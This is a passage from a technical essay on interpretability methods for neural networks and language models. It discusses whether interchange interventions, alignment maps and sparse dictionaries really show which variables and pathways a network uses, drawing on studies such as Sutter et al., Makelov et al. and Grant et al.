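A free map could still pass a fixed set of checks on many later blocks. Suppose an intervention changes the order of the names in a sentence, and some real sentence has exactly the resulting combination. The map can place the mixed state extremely close to that sentence's natural state. Every later block then behaves almost exactly as it does on a real input, and passes any check that tolerates small errors. In the AND example, the three new states that must produce the output 1 could sit at (1, 3.01), (1, 3.02) and (1, 3.03), beside the natural state for input 11. An extra training objective that pulls mixed states towards natural ones, such as the one used in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), therefore wouldn't block an entirely free map, though it may help with more limited maps.

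The construction fails if the layer has lost information it needs. If the hidden layer in the example had only its first unit, the inputs 00, 01 and 10 would all produce the same hidden state. Inserting $x_1$ from input 10 into input 01 should give 1, while inserting it from input 00 should give 0. No map could produce both results, because the two source states would be identical. But language models give different prompts different internal states, so information loss rarely blocks the construction in practice.

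Finite precision also limits the proof. It needs each coordinate to identify the whole input, but a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. An analyst can avoid this limit by assigning many coordinates to one variable, as researchers usually do.

Restricting the map is more effective. No linear map works in the AND example if we swap a single coordinate. When source and base have the same first unit, a linear swap changes that unit by a constant $d$ times the difference between their second units. Inserting input 10 into input 01, where this difference is 1, must raise the first unit from 0 to above 0.5, so $d$ must be above 0.5. Inserting input 10 into input 00, where the difference is 2, then raises the first unit above 1, so the network outputs 1 although the algorithm's answer is 0.

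Requiring the map to be smooth is a much weaker constraint. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of points, including the 16 in the example, to any other set of the same size, though the map may have to be very steep in places. Linear maps miss codes like the onion code and can still exploit spurious pathways, as with the idle gender neuron that Sutter and colleagues describe.

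Researchers already use more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate variables in language models. One entry extended distributed alignment search with a multilayer perceptron, and in some settings its IIA reached 100 percent at its best layer. The theorem makes such a score hard to interpret unless something else limits the map, such as a test on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues discuss such remedies in their response to the theorem.

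### The equality task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using maps of increasing complexity. Their first network was a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 16 units. They trained it on the hierarchical equality task, $(a = b) = (c = d)$, where each of the four objects is a vector of four numbers. The network was more than 99 percent accurate.

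The researchers compared three kinds of map. The identity map left the units as they were, and a greedy search chose which ones to swap. The linear map was a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The most flexible map was a reversible network, which splits the hidden state into two halves and repeatedly adds a non-linear function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes these steps, so the map is always invertible. Each map could learn from 1.28 million swaps, and they measured IIA on new ones.

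With the identity map, IIA was generally lowest. With linear maps, it was higher but fell substantially at the third and last layer, both for an algorithm that computes $a = b$ and $c = d$ separately and for one that stores only $a = b$. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the early layers hold these variables and the last one doesn't. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer.

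The reversible network also did well when the original network was untrained. Its best run out of five exceeded 80 percent at the first layer, where guessing would give about 50. Simpler maps did better only as training progressed. An untrained network doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption, but that assumption matters only for runs without swaps, which IIA doesn't count. The untrained readout still gives "yes" for some hidden states and "no" for others, which is enough for a flexible map to use.

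Sutter and colleagues also report that in untrained networks, maps were easier to find for later layers than for earlier ones. If the depth of the remaining network made these false matches possible, we would expect maps to be easier to find for earlier layers, which have more of the network after them.

One algorithm copies the whole vector $a$ into a variable and does all the comparisons afterwards. Its IIA stayed around 50 percent at all layers with every map, even the reversible network. The researchers found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million, and repeating the check with ten random seeds gave the same result. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the network being studied had discarded the exact value of $a$, which would violate the second assumption.

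The reversible network was probably too small for the task. When the researchers trained it on 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99 percent accuracy on them, but on the full training set of 1.28 million, its training accuracy never rose above 55 percent. A map of limited size can therefore memorise a small set of arbitrary answers but not a large one. The maps in these experiments were flexible, but not as unrestricted as the theorem allows, so they still ruled out some algorithms.

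### Language models that can't do the task

The second set of experiments used the name task from the GPT-2 study, with prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They swapped half of the coordinates and checked only which of the two names the model gave a higher probability.

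Only the two larger models learned the task. But when the map was a reversible network, IIA was perfect for all four models before training, when their weights were still random. After full training, IIA was lower for the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of these models had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract.

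The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight reversible layers had near-perfect IIA at every step tested, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps reveal when the model acquires the algorithm, but they say they can't justify it formally. Linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

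A failed search is weak evidence that no match exists. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly after about step 6,000. Anyone who had stopped earlier would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different seeds, they failed to find a good map for one, and they suspect they hadn't tuned the training well enough.

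The test sentences in these experiments were new, but they reused names from the sentences used to train the map. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the match with the untrained model disappeared. With the fully trained model, the reversible network still reached perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well.

The likely reason is that an untrained model has no general way of copying a name from the prompt to the output. The map has to learn separately which hidden states produce "Juana" and which produce "Kristi", and what it learns doesn't help with a name it has never encountered. A trained model can already copy names, so the map only has to change which one it copies.

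Testing on new names therefore distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't. It doesn't show that the trained model uses this particular algorithm, because a flexible map might also match that model to a different algorithm on new names.

### Two algorithms for one task

Sutter and colleagues examined that problem with a task that has two natural solutions. The input is six vectors. Let $P$ mean that the first and second are equal, $Q$ that the third and fourth are equal, and $R$ that the fifth and sixth are equal. The answer is yes if $Q$ is true and at least one of $P$ and $R$ is true. One algorithm computes $P$ AND $Q$, then $Q$ AND $R$, and joins the results with OR. The other computes $P$ OR $R$ and joins the result to $Q$ with AND. The two algorithms always give the same answer to an ordinary input, but they respond differently to interventions.

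The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm by swapping values in fixed units of its second layer and rewarding it for giving the answers that this algorithm predicts. They then froze the network and tested both algorithms on that layer. With linear maps, IIA was essentially perfect for the first algorithm and about 75 percent for the second. The difference almost vanished with reversible networks.

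They repeated the experiment with the second algorithm built in. With linear maps, the correct algorithm again scored higher than its rival, which scored about 65 percent, but with reversible networks both algorithms scored perfectly.

This is stronger evidence than the results on untrained models, because the researchers knew what each network had learned. They could identify the right algorithm with a linear map but not with a flexible one, although the frozen layers after the hidden state were the same in both tests. However, the training had placed the variables in separate units, where a linear map can easily find them, so this doesn't show that linear maps would succeed if a network had learned a non-linear code by itself.

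### Why do linear maps fail at the third layer?

The drop in linear IIA at the third layer of the equality network may occur because too little of the network remains to combine the two variables, or because the network has already merged them into the answer.

The first explanation is enough to cause a drop. As Sutter and colleagues define this network, only a linear readout follows the third layer. After a linear swap, the final score is therefore a sum of one part from the source and one from the base, and the answer is yes if the sum is above zero. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the source's part when $a = b$ is true and when it is false, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the base's part when $c = d$ is true and when it is false. The algorithm needs

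$$p_1 + q_1 > 0, \quad p_0 + q_0 > 0, \quad p_1 + q_0 < 0, \quad p_0 + q_1 < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives a positive total for the four numbers, but adding the last two gives a negative total for the same numbers. At most three of the four inequalities can therefore hold, so no linear map can reach an IIA above about 75 percent at this layer, however clearly the layer stores the two variables. This limit doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the remaining network can still apply a ReLU.

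There is also evidence that the variables were merging. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the hidden states of different inputs. Between the first and third layers, this distance grew from 0.024 to 0.089 on average for states with different answers, but only from 0.011 to 0.015 for states that differed in at least one of the two equalities. By the third layer, an input with two matching pairs could lie very close to one with none, since the answer to both is yes. This is to be expected, because a linear readout can give the right answer only if the network has already computed it.

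The task with two algorithms helps separate the explanations. In the algorithm that ends with OR, a linear readout could do the last step by adding the two variables and checking whether the sum exceeds 0.5, so the 75 percent limit doesn't apply. But in networks trained on the task without either algorithm built in, linear IIA for this algorithm still fell towards 50 percent in the later layers, about what it would be if the swaps had no effect. The algorithm that ends with AND scored higher in those layers.

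A lack of remaining depth can't explain that drop. The later layers may never have kept the first algorithm's variables, or they may have stopped storing them in linear form. Sutter and colleagues tentatively suggest the second explanation, because linear IIA in the last two layers rose early in training and then fell.

For the equality task, both explanations probably contribute. A linear probe for $a = b$ at the third layer would help to tell them apart. If the probe succeeded, the variable would still be linearly encoded there, and the main obstacle would be how few layers remain. The reversible network reached near-perfect IIA at this layer with the same linear readout, so having few later layers mattered only because the map was linear.

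## Does the right output show that the network normally reads the state that way?

Requiring alignment maps to be linear rules out the look-up tables of the previous section, because a linear map cannot store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. But a linear swap can still put the network into a hidden state that no real input produces. The remaining layers may then compute the output through a pathway that is inactive on every real input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) still counts the swap as a success if the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

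The obvious fix is to count only interventions that leave the network in a natural state, meaning one it produces on some real input without intervention. Whether this is enough to justify treating the whole remaining network as the reader depends on how unnatural states arise and on what "natural" means.

### Two routes to the same output

In the hand-built equality network from the first section, the swap happened to land on a state that the network also produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a smaller network where swaps go wrong. Its input is a number $x$, its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

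$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit could change the output a lot, but it is always 0. The input affects the output through the third unit.

With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The analyst could also swap the coordinate along the direction halfway between the first two units. The inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second, so this swap adds half the difference to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, now computed as 2 × 2 + 1, but this time the change came from the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

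Swapping parts of one natural state into another can easily produce a state outside the natural set. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for single coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every such mixture of their points.

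Grant and colleagues also examined three common ways of editing language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping coordinates found by distributed alignment search. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They measured these distances with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one set have to travel to match the other. The result shows that unnatural states are common, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

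### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the name task described earlier. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the heads that write the position of the names and the heads that read it, and it seems to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained distributed alignment search to find one direction among this MLP's 3,072 hidden units that would make the model choose the wrong name, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how far each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the other name:

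| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the output matrix maps to zero. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted the part that three name-copying heads do not read as disconnected.

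The residual-stream direction passed both checks and the MLP direction failed both. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, and they expect such illusions in nearly every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP doesn't need to have learned anything for this to happen, since they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing its weights with random numbers.

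Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that earlier layers make a representation vary in many directions, which can include directions that the next component ignores. A faithful direction can therefore have a large disconnected part too.

They illustrate this with the three-unit network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while swapping along the full direction moves it from 1 to 5. The direction that everyone agrees is right therefore keeps only 20 percent of its effect.

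The figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, brings the output all the way to 5. But rescaling does the same for the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the right direction keeps. Either way, Wu and colleagues are correct that the check fails to single out the right direction in this network.

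They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP swap changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2 percent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 percent of the prompts right, so they conclude that the search found nothing. The correct name's lead can halve without changing the model's answer, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond in their own paper that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

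A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, has a more serious flaw because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the answer of the one source used to train it.

Makelov and colleagues' best evidence is that swapping the whole MLP state did not make the model choose the wrong name. The swap uses no learned direction, doesn't depend on how one splits a vector, and gives the MLP's output matrix an input that it receives on a real prompt. Makelov and colleagues admit that two parts of the MLP could both carry the position and cancel each other out, which a swap of the whole state would hide. They find this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect.

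The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that works only under intervention is part of how the network works. Output alone can't settle this, because it is the same in both descriptions.

### When an unnatural state does harm

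Grant and colleagues call an edited state *divergent* if it lies outside the set of states that the network produces on real inputs of the intended class. For example, if an edit is meant to make the network treat an input as plural, the relevant states are the ones it produces on real plural inputs.

Some divergence is harmless. Let $\psi$ be the computation that the analyst wants to explain and $X$ a set of hidden states. A change $v$ is in the *behavioural null-space* if

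$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Whether a change is harmless depends on $\psi$, the reader. Grant and colleagues note that $\psi$ often means everything from the edited layer to the output, and that a change that doesn't affect the output can still alter a layer in between. Conversely, if the next block of a transformer ignores $v$, later blocks may still respond to it, because the residual stream carries $v$ on to them.

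Divergence does harm when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural states in that context but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues construct one with a four-number hidden state that feeds three ReLU units:

$$\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network answers A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 0 for all four of these states.

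To change the answer from B to A, an analyst might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state. The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at 0, but the third rises to 0.5, so the answer changes to A through a unit that no real input activates. The second B state also changes to A, but through the first unit, which real A inputs also use. Both edits count as successes if we look only at the answer.

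A hidden pathway can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends partly on a context signal. On natural states, C wins only when this signal exceeds 1.25. After the first B state is edited, the third unit raises C's score by 0.5, and C wins when the signal exceeds 0.75. An analyst who tests only with the signal at 0 will always get A and miss the change. With the signal at 1, the edited state gives C, although none of the four natural states would.

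Ruling out dormant changes would mean testing every context, which is rarely possible. In this example, the problem is visible in the next layer, where a normally silent unit is active. Grant and colleagues suggest auditing active units as a safeguard. This gives the next-block reader a practical advantage, at least for detecting pathways that start in the next block.

Their main remedy is to train the alignment map to produce more natural states. For each swap, they average the natural states from inputs that have the variable values the algorithm would have after the swap, and penalise the map when the edited state is far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic task, training on the penalty alone instead of on the network's answers reduced the earth mover's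 distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent.

More natural swaps also transferred better to classes that the map had not seen. Over 30 training runs, IIA was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA. This is evidence that naturalness is useful, but Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

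An average of natural states need not be natural either. In the example with three units, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 for this state, so the network assigns it to class B.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a swap can use a pathway that is active on real inputs and still mislead. Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first is the idle gender neuron from the first section, and the second makes the next verb singular when it is below zero and plural when it is above. The second coordinate is −0.5 for singular subjects, so the state is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

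Every swap of one coordinate under a linear map has the form

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w,$$

where $h_b$ is the base state, $h_s$ is the source state, $r$ is the direction along which the map measures the difference, and $w$ is the direction in which it adds that difference. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. If we choose the direction at 45 degrees to both coordinates, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the difference along it between "woman" and "man" is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding this to the state for "man" gives (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, and the model continues with "are".

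Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates two groups of inputs, with a *steering direction*, which controls an output, even though the network doesn't connect the two. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case in which the network ignores the discriminative direction and never uses the steering direction on real inputs. In other parasite features, the network may use both directions, but for separate purposes.

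The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always produce such a feature if

$$\frac{m}{s} > \frac{M + t}{2\delta}.$$

Here each group lies more than $\delta$ from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and $s$ is the largest spread within a group. Along the steering direction, $t$ is the threshold beyond which the output is certain, $M$ is the largest natural value, and $m$ is the smallest gap between a natural value and the threshold. The map must amplify the difference between source and base enough that a swap between groups pushes any state across the threshold, but not so much that a swap within a group changes the output. The inequality guarantees that some amount of amplification meets both conditions.

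A rotation can't amplify, so the groups must be further apart, with $\delta > M + t$, and the spread within each group must also be small. In the example, each group lies a distance of 1 from the midpoint and $M$ is 0.5, so a rotation works for any threshold below 0.5.

Sutter and colleagues then searched for the gender-to-number feature in real models, without adding a neuron. They trained two kinds of map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. One was a rotation, and the other was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. They scored each by how much a swap raised the log-odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with the rotation and 2.83 with the more flexible map, so the swap multiplied the odds of the intended form by about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well as the flexible map, scoring 2.53 to its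 2.46. By comparison, the flexible map scored 4.3, a factor of about 74, on ordinary number agreement in Pythia, where the feature is real.

This parasite is easy to reject because nobody would propose that a model picks verbs by gender. A more worrying one concerns addition. To compute 27 + 64, a model might store a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers and worked best at layer 20.

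Two checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found. Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, though other components may have compensated. The second check is stronger evidence. Sutter and colleagues could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy each time. Since the training works for all of these numbers, its success with 10 gives no reason to believe that the model normally adds 10 this way.

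They also plotted the model's response to every point in the two dimensions. For ordinary number agreement, natural singular and plural states each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. In the parasitic cases, both groups lay side by side in a region where the output didn't change, so a swap had an effect only if it moved the state out of that region.

### Do more layers mean more hidden pathways?

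Output-based tests may become less trustworthy as more layers follow the edit, because a longer remainder of the network contains every pathway that a shorter one does, plus others. There is little evidence for this, and none of these studies varied the number of later layers while keeping everything else the same.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* found that edits to the residual stream caused large deviations that persisted through later layers, which fits the suspicion.

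*Steered Generation* (2026) reports that these deviations are ten to a hundred times as large as those that follow edits to attention queries. Later blocks therefore also receive unusual inputs, though this doesn't show that hidden pathways respond to them.

Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, because the query matrices of the remaining heads together cover the whole space. They therefore treated only the three heads that copy the name as the reader, and those heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. If the reader were the whole remaining network, no direction would count as disconnected, and the check would be uninformative. A single attention block may cause the same problem, because its twelve heads have 12 × 64 = 768 query dimensions, enough to cover the space.

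The scores for the gender-to-number feature also fit the suspicion in the late layers, but they would fall to 0 by the end whether the feature was real or parasitic. In Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map scored around 2 or more in most layers from 1 to 21, then 0.37 at layer 24 and 0 at layer 27, the last. Sutter and colleagues edited the state at the subject, while the model predicts the verb at a later word, so an edit can't change the verb once no attention block remains to carry information between the two words. The score at layer 0 was only 0.24, even though that layer has the most layers after it.

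The constructed examples show that the right output can be misleading even when few layers follow the state. The three-unit network has only a linear readout after its hidden state, and Grant and colleagues' hidden pathway needs only one layer of ReLU units. Counting fewer later layers as the reader would not have prevented either problem. Measuring the next layer's activity as well as the output would have helped with the hidden pathway.

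### Does requiring natural states repair the criterion?

The requirement excludes some false readings. The state (3, 2, 1) fails because the second unit is never 2 on real inputs, and (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) fails for a similar reason. The requirement also excludes the gender parasite if "natural" means natural for the intended class. Real sentences about a woman lead to "is", so a swap that produced one of their states would also give "is", contradicting the parasitic algorithm.

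If a state counts as natural whenever some real input produces it, the test can fail to exclude the parasite. Apart from the idle neuron, the state (0, 0.5) is equivalent for the later layers to that of a plural subject. Sutter and colleagues note that, for parasites in general, an edited state may be one that the model naturally produces on other inputs. To exclude the parasite, the analyst has to sort the natural states by the variables of the algorithm under test, so what counts as natural depends partly on the hypothesis.

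Requiring an edited state to be exactly natural, meaning that some input produces it, is too strict. Even the correct swap in the three-unit network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, because inputs always make the first and third units equal. In a language model, different prompts almost never share a hidden state, so an edited state that is exactly natural at every word is the state of one particular prompt. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 would have to produce the state of a prompt such as 20 + 61, and the model's answer of 81 would show only that it can add 20 and 61.

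Analysts therefore have to accept states that are close enough to natural ones, and the result depends on how they measure closeness. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a Gaussian distribution to natural activations and flags edited ones whose Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction, exceeds 2. In $d$ dimensions, the squared distance averages about $d$ over the data used for the fit. A typical natural state with 768 dimensions would have a distance of about 28, so the threshold as written would flag nearly all natural states.

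Other measures can be too lenient. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But 95 percent of pairs of natural states had a similarity of at least 0.997, so the measure hardly distinguishes one natural state from another. The study's control is more convincing, because edits at the next token moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is evidence against general disruption as the cause, though a hidden pathway at the first token could produce the same contrast.

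Richer descriptions of the natural states may work better. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept predictions closer to the intended ones than steering in a straight line did. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to keep edits close to natural states. These methods define "natural" by the fitted curve or the diffusion model, and either can be wrong about rare states.

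The three-unit network shows that allowing harmless divergence doesn't remove the difficulty. The natural state for the intended answer is (5, 0, 5). The correct swap gives (1, 0, 5) and the illusory one gives (3, 2, 1). Neither state's difference from (5, 0, 5) changes the readout's output, so both divergences count as harmless. If we instead measure from the nearest natural states, (3, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 2) respectively, both differences change the output, so both divergences count as harmful. Neither choice distinguishes the correct swap from the illusory one. To do that, we have to look inside the readout and see which unit supplied the change.

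Requiring natural states therefore solves only part of the problem. The requirement catches crude departures and, with the right classes, some parasites, and the transfer results suggest that it makes alignment maps more reliable. But the requirement alone can't define what the network reads, because we have to choose a reader before we can decide which departures to allow.

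## Can a fixed number of later layers serve as a compromise?

A bounded-depth reader, made up of the next $k$ blocks, can decode a state in several steps and still allows fewer contrived codes than the whole remaining network does. But it is difficult to find a $k$ that keeps both advantages.

A retrained reader is very permissive even at $k = 2$, since two ReLU layers as wide as those in GPT-2 small can fit about four million alternating colours along a line. With a small $k$, a frozen reader misses information that stays in the residual stream until later layers use it. It needs 14 blocks to include the link from head 0.1 to head 7.3 in GPT-2 small, and more than 36 to include the step at which Llama follows its pointer.

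The same $k$ also means different things in different models. Fourteen blocks make up more than half of GPT-2 small but less than a tenth of an 80-layer Llama. In the Pythia models, where each layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, 14 blocks are only seven successive steps.

One could instead define $k$ as a share of the network's depth. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, cite Wolfram and Schein's comparison of several dozen language models. Layers at the same relative depth tended to produce similar patterns of activation, as if deeper models stretched the same progression over more layers. This is a reason to prefer a share to a fixed number, but it doesn't determine which share to use.

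### What evidence could set k?

The most direct evidence comes from skipping one layer and measuring the effect on later ones, but the answer depends on how researchers summarise the results. Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect across prompts and positions, because some later layers may matter only for an occasional deep computation. *From Words to Amino Acids* also reports maximum effects. Averages would give these rare effects less weight and probably favour a smaller number of later layers, $k$.

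No single $k$ is likely to suit every layer of a model. Csordás and colleagues applied the readout of Llama 3.1 70B to intermediate hidden states and compared the predictions with the final ones. They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. If so, the readout is the main reader of much of what those layers write. Halfway through the model's 80 layers, the readout is still 40 layers away, so a reader with a smaller $k$ would miss it.

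How long a signal lasts is also a poor guide to when a block reads it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an experiment that added small vectors to the residual stream at different depths and measured how much of each survived to the end. The survival score was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11. Random directions, which nothing in the model had learned to read, survived best at every depth.

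*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) proposes a measure that comes closer to what we need. It asks whether the output of one layer changes how later layers compute. If two layers add $b_1$ and $b_2$ to a state $x$, their joint effect is what remains of their combined contribution after we subtract what each would add by itself:

$$b_2(x + b_1(x)) - b_2(x).$$

This is zero if the second layer does the same thing whether or not the first one runs. The method extends to effects that need three or more layers together, and the study follows them during training. An analyst could set $k$ at the group size beyond which such effects become negligible. But group size doesn't measure how far apart the layers are. Two layers 30 blocks apart form a group of two, so a reader of two consecutive blocks would not include both.

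*Crosscoders*, which learn one set of features from several layers at once, could also help in choosing $k$ by showing how many layers a typical feature draws on. *fmxcoders* (2026) tested crosscoders on Pythia-410M by removing the information from one layer at a time. On average, a feature depended on only one or two layers, although its output weights were spread evenly over all the layers. This doesn't justify a $k$ of 1 or 2, since *fmxcoders* attributes the result to flaws in how crosscoders learn. The features that drew on several layers picked out concepts such as US states and cities, while those tied to one layer often detected surface patterns such as digits.

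### Which reader does each feature-learning method use?

Researchers who try to break hidden states into features face a similar choice, because their training objective determines which parts of the network a feature must affect. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes an activation $s_i$ for each feature, most of them zero, and uses these activations to build a reconstruction $\hat h_\ell$ of the hidden state $h_\ell$. A sparsity penalty, such as $S = \lambda \sum_i |s_i|$, keeps the number of active features low.

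The main methods differ in what they ask the features to reproduce:

- A local sparse autoencoder reproduces the hidden state itself. Its loss is $\lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + S$.
- A *transcoder* imitates one MLP block. It receives the block's input and predicts its output $m_\ell$, with the loss $\lVert m_\ell - \hat m_\ell \rVert^2 + S$.
- A *cross-layer transcoder* lets each feature contribute to the predicted output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is $\hat m_\ell = \sum_{j \le \ell} W_{j \to \ell}\, s_j$, where $s_j$ contains the activations at layer $j$. The loss is $\sum_\ell \lVert m_\ell - \hat m_\ell \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty.
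- An *end-to-end dictionary* reproduces the model's final predictions. The frozen later layers run on $\hat h_\ell$ and give the probabilities $\hat y$ instead of the usual $y$. The loss is $\text{KL}(\hat y, y) + S$, where the KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

A local autoencoder has no reader, since its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks, and the reader in that case is the next block. For an end-to-end dictionary, the reader is the whole remaining network. A cross-layer transcoder is harder to classify because its features predict the outputs of later MLPs through fitted matrices, without passing through the layers in between.

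Each of these methods uses either the next block or all the remaining layers, perhaps because there is no good reason to stop anywhere in between.

### End-to-end dictionaries and altered pathways

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared local and end-to-end training directly. They worried that a local autoencoder would spend much of its capacity on patterns in the data that make no difference to the model's behaviour. But an end-to-end dictionary has a weakness of its own, because it could reproduce the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They therefore tested a third version, which also penalises changes to the hidden states at later layers:

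$$\text{KL}(\hat y, y) + S + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat h_j - h_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. Most of their experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6, with dictionaries of 46,080 features. They compared three dictionaries that raised the model's prediction loss, normally 3.139, by similar amounts:

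| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active features by more than half, but it left the hidden states at every later layer much further from the originals than the local autoencoder did. With the extra term, the errors in later layers were almost the same as the local autoencoder's, and the dictionary still used only about half as many active features. The same pattern appeared at layers 2 and 10.

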